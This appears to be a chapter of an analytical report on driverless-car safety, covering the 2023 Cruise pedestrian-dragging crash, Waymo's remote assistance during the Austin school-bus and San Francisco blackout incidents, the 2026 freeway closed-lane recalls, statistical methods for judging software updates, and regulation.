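Designers have to decide before release which response the car will use in which circumstances, so a fallback is a built-in tactic and can be wrong in the same ways as a rule about overtaking. Its errors may also take longer to appear, because a fleet changes lanes thousands of times a day but may first use its fallback for a rare kind of crash when someone is already hurt.

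Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, had a set of fallbacks for malfunctions, graded by how well the car could still drive. With a trivial fault, a car finished its shift. With a more serious one, it returned to the depot, pulled over at the roadside, or used its backup system to steer clear of junctions while slowing to a stop. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane. A separate set of rules covered collisions, and those rules failed in October 2023.

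### The Cruise collision

On the night of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a Nissan hit her and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what happened from the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed a partly redacted version of Exponent's report with California's Public Utilities Commission.

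| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman. The Cruise car was tracking both, but its planning had not allowed for a collision between them. |
| −0.8 | She landed in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead. This was the last moment at which braking could have avoided her. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car began to brake and steer. |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph. |
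| 0.2 | Its left front wheel ran over her. |
| 1.8 | It stopped, and almost immediately moved off again. |
| 5.8 | It registered a fault because one wheel was turning differently from the others, and began an immediate stop. |
| 8.8 | It came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

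The car detected the impact. Its response depended partly on which side of the car had made contact, which it inferred from where its sensors had last located the object. The woman was lying mostly out of the lidar's view, and it could detect only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and remained where it was. For this side impact, its rule was to pull over into the outermost lane.

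The car was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not treat the position as a proper stopping place. Two factual errors led to the wrong manoeuvre. The software's difficulty classifying the woman made no difference, because the collision rules treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person.

Exponent found no sign in the maintenance records that a hardware or software fault had contributed. The car stopped because a check meant to detect malfunctions reacted to the wheel that was turning differently from the others. The software never identified a person under the car after the impact.

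Exponent calls the wrong classification of the impact the root cause, but the rule was also partly at fault. Cruise wanted its cars to get out of traffic after a collision, which is sensible when two cars have scraped each other. But someone hit by the side of a car can also end up underneath it. If the rule had been to stay still after hitting a person until somebody confirmed where that person was, the car would have stayed put despite both errors. Under that rule, though, a car might block a lane for several minutes after a harmless bump.

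Cruise updated its software to keep a car stationary after a crash like this one, and in November it filed a recall covering 950 vehicles. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because, according to the state, the company had not disclosed the second movement.

In January 2026 a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a student pedestrian, who had minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote Waymo worker in Michigan called the emergency services, and only later directed the car to the kerb. The student had already walked clear. The dragging in San Francisco would have been prevented if that car had also stopped and waited for a person to decide when it could move.

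### How remote assistance works

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle but does not steer it. The vehicle's software sends the person a question, often with a suggested answer, and then decides how to carry out the advice. At most companies the staff cannot drive the vehicle remotely, but Tesla's staff can do so at up to 10 mph.

Those details come from an inquiry by the US senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Replying for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, Interiano (2026) said in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answers a lorry's request, it should carry out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as leaving the motorway. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, gave more detail in a letter that the senator's office released with Interiano's. Waymo's staff check whether a car is clean or occupied,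 answer queries about what is in front of it and suggest paths round obstacles. They take seconds on average to answer, and the car resolves most of its queries before the answer arrives.

About 70 of these agents were on duty at any time in February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their staff help. But Waymo's staffing limits how much time its agents can spend helping. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet was giving about 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents never paused, they could spend an average of only 11,760 × 60 / 400,000, or about 1.8 minutes, on each ride.

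Waymo's cars do nearly all their driving without help, and people are not secretly driving them. But how often the cars get help is a poor measure of how much the help matters. Ten seconds of advice may decide whether a car gets past a badly marked road closure or blocks the street until someone comes to collect it.

### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as the law requires. It was the first vehicle to do so, according to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

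Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went by. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A car behind it followed, and nobody was hurt.

Here the car was waiting until a person's wrong answer let it proceed, so the failure differed somewhat from the software defect behind Waymo's December 2025 recall. Four human drivers had already broken the same law without any advice. But Waymo and the other companies had assured Markey that their vehicles can reject bad advice, and his office points out that this one did not. The car presumably had some evidence that the signals were on, or it would have had less reason to stop and request help.

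A car can allow for mistaken answers by combining them with its own evidence. Suppose its software puts the chance that the signals are on at 90 per cent. Suppose also that agents answer "no" once in 100 times when the signals are on, and 99 times in 100 when they are off. After a "no", the chance that the signals are on is

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108, or about 8 per cent.

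A one-in-twelve chance of driving past children is far too high, so the car should keep waiting and ask a second agent. A second opinion helps less if both agents see the same poor picture, because they are likely to make the same mistake.

Nobody has yet explained why the agent answered no. Markey's office wonders whether a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence was to blame. Both seem unlikely, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo puts the typical delay from its American centres at 150 milliseconds, which would matter only if the signals had just come on. The agent may have had an unclear image or answered too quickly.

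The NTSB has since added another case to its investigation, in which a Waymo passed a school bus on 25 March (Talk 1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*, 2026). The agency had not published a probable cause by early December. Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

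### Ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty of relying on human help in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which discussed people who monitor industrial plants and aircraft. She observed that designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable, and then leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest.

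Automation also makes people worse at the tasks it leaves to them. An operator who rarely controls the plant by hand loses the skill and has little recent experience of how the plant behaves. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Most of the job is watching for rare faults, and experiments since the 1940s had shown that even motivated people can't do this well for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

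Later evidence largely supports her. In a 2021 study by Ian Reagan and colleagues, volunteers drove cars with driver assistance for a month. Those whose cars could steer within a lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the beginning. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds to resume control when there was no urgency. A car at motorway speed travels some 800 metres in 26 seconds.

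Newer evidence about lost skill comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent of the time after. The two periods involved different patients, so lost skill may not explain the whole fall.

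Remote assistance avoids part of the problem. Waymo's agents answer short questions, and the car handles emergencies without them. They don't have to watch a car for hours in case it makes a mistake, as the operator in Uber's test car was supposed to. The agents also get constant practice at answering, and Waymo retrains them every six months.

But an agent enters each scene in the middle, without having driven down the street, and has only seconds to make sense of it. If nearly all the questions an agent sees about school buses have the same answer, the agent may start giving it out of habit. Companies could check for this by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the agents' work and counting errors, including those on rare cases.

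### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's designers had foreseen dark signals. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the company's cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and sometimes request confirmation from remote assistance before going. Waymo had adopted these confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

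Requests for human help worked for several hours in this power cut too. At about 5 pm, requests started arriving much faster than usual, and agents took longer to answer. In a filing with the state's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) says that its cars are designed to wait until an agent deals with their request, so some stood still at the dark junctions. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5.55 pm.

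Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some because of ordinary congestion. Several news reports describe about 1,500 stranded robotaxis, which confuses the number of stops with the number of cars. After over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo's staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and police officers or other first responders had to move two, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

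SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, one of them at the substation. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, notes that agents may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car as a separate problem, because the cars may have to move in a particular order.

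Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars did do what their designers intended, but the specification required them to wait for an answer, which was safe only if answers came quickly. Waymo had a fallback for a lost connection, in which the car finds a place to pull over. On 20 December the connection worked but the answer was late, so a car could sit in the junction waiting.

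### Why the queue grew

A simple queue with invented numbers shows how staffing that is generous on a normal day can fail so badly. A fleet has 800 cars, and each sends one request an hour on average. An agent needs 30 seconds per request and can therefore answer 120 an hour. The 800 requests would keep 6.7 agents busy, so the company puts ten on duty.

This works very well if the requests arrive independently. One car meets a confusing roadworks sign while another meets a fallen branch, and the requests are mostly spread out over time. By the standard formula for such queues, about one request in six has to wait, and the average wait over all requests is under two seconds.

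Then the power fails, and each moving car sends a request every ten minutes. The 800 cars now send 80 requests a minute, but ten agents can answer only 20, so the queue at first grows by 60 cars a minute. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly as it lengthens. It levels off when 200 cars are still moving, because they send 20 requests a minute, which the agents can answer. The other 600 are standing at junctions, and each waits 600/20 = 30 minutes for its answer.

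| Change | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 30 minutes |
| Double the agents to 20 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| Ask at only one dark signal in six | Hardly any | Under 2 seconds |

Doubling the staff to 20 agents would leave half the fleet stuck, and the company would need at least 40 to keep up. If the cars requested help less often, the original ten agents would be enough, because the number of requests would return to that of a normal day.

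A larger fleet doesn't help. Independent requests become more predictable as a fleet grows, so the company can manage with fewer spare agents per car. That leaves it less able to cope when a power cut affects every car in the area at once. Years of ordinary days are therefore a poor guide to how many agents the fleet will need in an earthquake.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo mainly reduced the number of requests for human help. It can now mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have the context to cross dark junctions with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond sooner. Waymo told city officials in March 2026 that it had improved its staffing for major incidents but did not say how many people it had added.

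In the invented queue, cutting the number of questions would have helped far more than adding staff, so it was probably the right priority. The drawback is that the cars now cross some junctions that a person would previously have checked. The marker is also specific to power cuts. If a software fault or a large protest confuses hundreds of cars at once, someone at Waymo has to recognise the problem and find another remedy. After a traffic breakdown on 4 July, San Francisco's mayor called for tighter state rules, according to KQED.

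Since July 2026, Californian law has required companies to run a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Missy Cummings wants regulators to go further and set rules for how companies use remote staff (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). A useful rule would limit how long a car waits for remote staff to answer. After 30 seconds without an answer, for example, a car at a junction where the traffic lights are out could take its turn as at a four-way stop, or pull over beyond the junction if it was still unsure.

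The case for human help is nevertheless strong. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the car and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together. There is good evidence that they are on ordinary days, since the cars that had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers could call on remote assistants. Without these assistants, more cars would get stuck, or designers would have to let the cars guess.

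That record contains very few days on which a whole fleet needed help at once. A company could test for such days before the next blackout by simulating its fleet in a city where the traffic lights are out. It could delay every reply to a car's request for help by half an hour and count how many junctions and fire stations the cars block.

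## Release, monitoring and correction

After release, a company has to find its cars' remaining faults on public roads, limit the harm and repair the software while the fleet carries passengers. Waymo had to do this repeatedly in 2026 because its cars drove into closed freeway lanes. At the end of November it still had no final remedy for this fault.

### Thirteen entries in spring

Waymo added freeway driving in three cities in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reports that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and that five more did the same on 19 April. A company safety committee met on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until the cars had better information about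 closures and responded to them better.

That did not prevent the next failure, on 18 May, when seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. Waymo explained that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" had failed to recognise the construction zone. Engineers can correct the ranking of the two hazards if a car goes between the cones to avoid debris, but a better ranking makes no difference if the car never detects the construction zone. Waymo did not say how many cars made each error, and it left the form's separate field for the cause empty.

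Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on 8 June to conduct a recall, which is a formal notice to the regulator of a safety defect and its remedy. The recall covered 3,871 driving systems, all those capable of driverless freeway driving.

The version of the filing that NHTSA received on 17 June described the remedy only in outline. By 2 July Waymo had added the details:

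- The cars recognise freeway construction zones better.
- They give these zones a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards.
- They slow down when they detect that they may be in one.
- They respond better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo's staff identify planned closures better, and remote assistants can do more to help a car that has entered one.

This was a sensible design because the measures don't all depend on the same thing. A car that misses the cones may still slow down when it detects the machinery behind them. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and finished the updates on 29 June.

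### Eleven more in autumn

The fault recurred in October. The second recall filing, 26E086, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), lists at least eight more entries into closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Rivers takes that date from the recall documents, and it is consistent with KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which places the three cars on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

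The next day a Waymo tried to pass a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped using freeways in the rest of the country on 18 November and filed the second recall the following day. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries.

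| Waymo's response in 2026 | Next known entries |
|---|---|
| After 20 April: better information about closures and a better response to them | 18 May, seven cars |
| 16–29 June: new software, better tracking of planned closures and more remote help | From 1 October, eight entries |
| 6 November: software to reduce exposure to closed lanes | 9 November, three cars |
| By 18 November: no freeway driving | None possible |

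On 19 November Waymo also recalled the same vehicles over their response to police hand signals. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The software may have treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight, whereas a human driver would remember it. Waymo had finished the software update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

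### When to patch, restrict or stop

A company that discovers a dangerous fault can send out new software, narrow the operating domain or take the cars off the road. Narrowing the domain is usually the best first step, because engineers only need to know where the fault occurs and can work out the cause later. Waymo narrowed its domain within a day in both April and May.

How well a restriction works depends on whether the company can define the dangerous conditions. Waymo's flood limit failed because it depended on predicting storms. A ban on freeways is much more reliable because their locations are mapped and don't change with the weather. The strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers doesn't cover freeways, so it isn't a reason to keep the cars there while the company fixes a problem. The ban does make journeys longer, and some of the extra miles are on streets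 with pedestrians.

Releasing a patch without narrowing the domain is reasonable if the fault is minor, or if engineers can reproduce it and show that the patch removes it. Waymo had less reason for confidence in autumn, because two earlier corrections had failed to end the problem and a car entered a closed lane about once every five days between 1 October and 6 November. Yet its cars were still using freeways on 9 November. The entries may have looked like unrelated mistakes because they were spread over five weeks, whereas the seven in May happened on one day. But a company that has already recalled its cars for a fault should set a much lower threshold for restricting them if the fault recurs.

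Stopping the whole service makes sense when nobody can predict where the fault will occur, or when the restriction keeps failing. Waymo's cars could do most of their work on ordinary streets, so this fault did not justify a full stop.

Companies can also return to an older release. This would have been an option for the school-bus fault, because a particular update had introduced it. It would not have solved the freeway problem, because the version before the June software had the same kind of fault. Going back also restores every error that the newer release corrected.

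Developers can also send a new release to a few cars first. If Waymo had given the autumn software to only 5 per cent of its fleet, that group would have had about 0.55 entries on average in the 40 days to 9 November, since the whole fleet had 11. If entries occur independently, the chance that the group would have had none is e^(−0.55), or 58 per cent. A small first group is good for finding frequent errors, but it would probably have missed this one.

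Waymo decides when to lift its own restrictions, but California's order remains in place until the company shows the DMV that its correction works. The DMV has no power outside California, so the cars could keep using freeways in other states for another week, although they presumably had the same fault there.

### Whether a fix covers the whole class

Engineers repairing a fault can fairly easily write software that handles every reported case. To show that the repair also covers unreported cases, they first have to define the class by what the reported cases have in common. Here the class is lanes closed by someone with authority, and cones are only one sign of a closure. Workers also use barrels, illuminated arrows and parked lorries, and wind can knock half the cones over. A traffic break also belongs to the class, because the police have closed the road ahead even though nothing is standing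 on it.

Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, thinks the cars will have to encounter such situations one at a time, and that Waymo will correct the cars "recall by recall". But his own experience suggests that a general response can cover an unfamiliar case. When he first came across a traffic break in California, he didn't know what it was, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. Marron and colleagues recommend building this kind of general response into machines.

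Waymo could produce several kinds of evidence for such a general fix.

Engineers can develop a repair on some closures and test it on others of a different kind. For example, if a repair based only on Waymo's Phoenix entries would also have kept its cars out of the closed lanes in the Bay Area, the repair probably deals with more than ramp signs. A team that hasn't worked on the repair should choose the test cases, or the engineers may adjust the software until it passes them.

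Because the software may have ranked other dangers above construction zones, engineers should test lane closures in combination with those dangers. For example, a tester can put debris in the open lane, have a lorry brake suddenly and bring an ambulance up behind the car. The car needs an acceptable manoeuvre in each combination, which may be braking in its own lane.

A car could avoid every closed lane by stopping whenever it detects a cone. On a freeway this could cause a serious crash, so the tests should include open lanes that look closed, such as those with cones on the shoulder or cones that workers forgot to collect.

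Driving many miles without entering a closed lane is weak evidence that the repair works, because most freeway miles have no closure. If the old software entered the closed lane at one in every 200 closures, it would still have a 47 per cent chance, (199/200)^150, of passing 150 closures without entering any, so the same result from the repaired cars could easily be luck. By the rule of three, the repaired cars would have to pass about 600 closures without entering any to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate has fallen.

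They should also be 600 different closures. The thirteen entries in spring took place on only three dates, and cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place. Fifty cars that pass one row of cones correctly may provide little more evidence than one car.

The public accounts of the second filing list no entries between the restart on 25 June and the end of September. If there were none, 14 weeks without an entry could have led Waymo's engineers to conclude that the June repair had worked. The repair may have worked for the closures the cars met that summer, and the autumn closures may have been different. Waymo has not published enough about either set of closures for outsiders to tell.

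### What an update does to earlier evidence

Each repair also weakens the evidence about the rest of the software. A change that makes cars respond more strongly to cones could also make them brake for a child's orange toy, and the old release's record wouldn't show this. Koopman's proposal to restart the mileage count with each release discards the old record, but adding the miles from all releases together treats them as if the software had never changed.

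Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and their colleagues have developed a method between these two, called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, an engineer has to state before the test how likely every possible failure rate is. Few engineers can do this honestly. In the conservative version, they state only the few things they can defend, and the calculation fills in the rest with the assumptions least favourable to the car.

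Suppose an engineer has confidence θ that the new release makes a certain serious error at a rate of at most ε per mile. The company wants to show that the rate is no higher than b, a less demanding limit. In the worst case, a good car's rate is exactly ε, which makes a clean record as unlikely as it can be for a good car. A bad car's rate is just above b, where it is hardest to distinguish from a good one. After n miles without the error, the engineer can therefore be at least this confident that the rate is no higher than b:

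θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn)).

The old release's record helps to determine θ. Suppose that, from this long record, the engineer is 95 per cent confident that the old release makes the error at most 0.1 times per million miles. She is also 90 per cent confident that the new release is at least as good. In the worst case, the two beliefs are never wrong together, so the chance that one of them is wrong is 5 + 10 = 15 per cent. She can therefore be at least 85 per cent confident that the new release meets the limit of 0.1.

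She now wants 95 per cent confidence that the new release makes the error at most once per million miles. The table shows how many miles the release must drive without the error to reach that confidence.

| Confidence that the new release is at least as good | Confidence carried over (θ) | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 0.2 million |
| 90% | 85% | 1.3 million |
| 60% | 55% | 3.0 million |
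| Start again, using the rule of three | None | 3.0 million |

The old record saves more than half of the driving if the engineer is 90 per cent sure about the update, and nothing if she is only 60 per cent sure. Most of the work therefore goes into justifying her confidence. Running both releases on the same recorded drives would help. Her confidence should also depend on how much of the software changed. It should be lower for a new prediction method, which affects nearly every manoeuvre, than for a corrected map. The people who wrote the update are probably not the best judges of it.

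In a 2020 paper, *On Reliability Assessment when a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-Better One*, Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao warn that an engineer should not simply apply her beliefs about an old release to a new one, even if she is certain that the new one is better. Suppose she thought the old release equally likely to make 0.1 or 10 errors per million miles, and she knows that the update would have reduced the higher rate to 1 and left the lower rate unchanged. If she applied her old beliefs to the new release, a million miles without an error would make her more than 99.99 per cent sure that it has the low rate, but she should be only 71 per cent sure. The update made a bad car's errors rarer and therefore harder to detect. A car that makes ten errors per million miles would almost certainly have shown one by then, while a car that makes one has a 37 per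 cent chance of a clean record.

The calculation assumes that the new release operates in the same conditions as the old one and that errors occur independently. The first assumption fails if the company also opens service in a snowy city, and the second fails if one badly marked closure causes errors in seven cars in a day.

### What authorities require

Each authority deals with unforeseen behaviour through reports, tests or an assessment of the company's methods, and none asks for a list of everything a machine might encounter.

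| Rule | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order (United States) | Nothing | Reports of crashes |
| UN regulation on automated driving | A safety case, tests and an audit of the company's safety management | Monitoring of cars in use and reports to the approval authority |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Great Britain) | Authorisation of vehicles that can drive safely and legally | Monitoring, with powers to investigate and suspend |
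| Directive 3000.09 (US Department of Defense) | Realistic testing, and review by senior officials for some weapons | New tests after changes to the system |

US federal law does not require companies to get approval before releasing driving software. NHTSA relies mainly on what it learns afterwards. Since 2021 it has ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and a June 2025 revision gives them five days to report the most serious ones. These reports can lead to investigations quickly. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that one prompted the investigation, opened on 28 January, into the Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica.

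The order covers crashes, so it did not require Waymo to report cars that entered closed lanes without hitting anything. NHTSA faced the same gap in reporting with the school buses. A separate rule gives a manufacturer five working days to notify the agency after deciding that a safety defect exists. Waymo met this deadline, since its board decided on 8 June and NHTSA dates the company's report to 12 June. But the five days usually start only when the company makes that decision, and seven weeks had passed since the committee first discussed the Phoenix entries.

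States can fill part of the gap. California acted against Waymo without waiting for a collision, and since July 2026 its police have been able to issue notices to companies whose driverless cars break traffic law.

The UN regulation of June 2026 requires more evidence before release. A manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and an authority examines how the company finds and corrects problems. The manufacturer must then monitor its vehicles in use and report safety-relevant events. Governments have at least six months to object before such a regulation takes effect, so no manufacturer had to follow it by early December. It will not bind Waymo in the United States, because the country belongs only to a parallel agreement that requires a government to consider adopting any rule it votes for.

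Britain's Act has the most useful definition for this kind of fault, because it treats a vehicle as driving legally if the risk that it will commit a traffic offence is acceptably low. Entering a closed lane would therefore count against the car even if nobody was near it. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold or falsify important safety information, which matters because an outside authority can rarely find an unknown fault without the company's data. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how strictly officials will apply it.

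The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons deals most explicitly with updates. The January 2023 version requires tests in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. After a system is changed, testers must check that its critical safety features have not been degraded, and they must test any new operating state, including any that results from machine learning. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended should break off or ask for instructions.

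These are good requirements, but the department applies them to itself, and outsiders can rarely check the results. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in urgent cases. Some weapons are exempt from the review, though they must still be tested. These include supervised systems that defend a base against sudden missile attacks. Patriot has this role, and its errors in 2003 show that such systems can be dangerous too.

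For driverless cars, regulators could close the largest gap by requiring companies to report certain dangerous acts whether or not anyone is hurt, starting with entering a closed lane and passing a stopped school bus. Companies should also have to report how many closures and school buses their cars encountered, and which software release was running. Without those counts, regulators can't tell whether eleven entries into closed lanes after a repair mean that the repair failed or that a larger fleet encountered far more closures.
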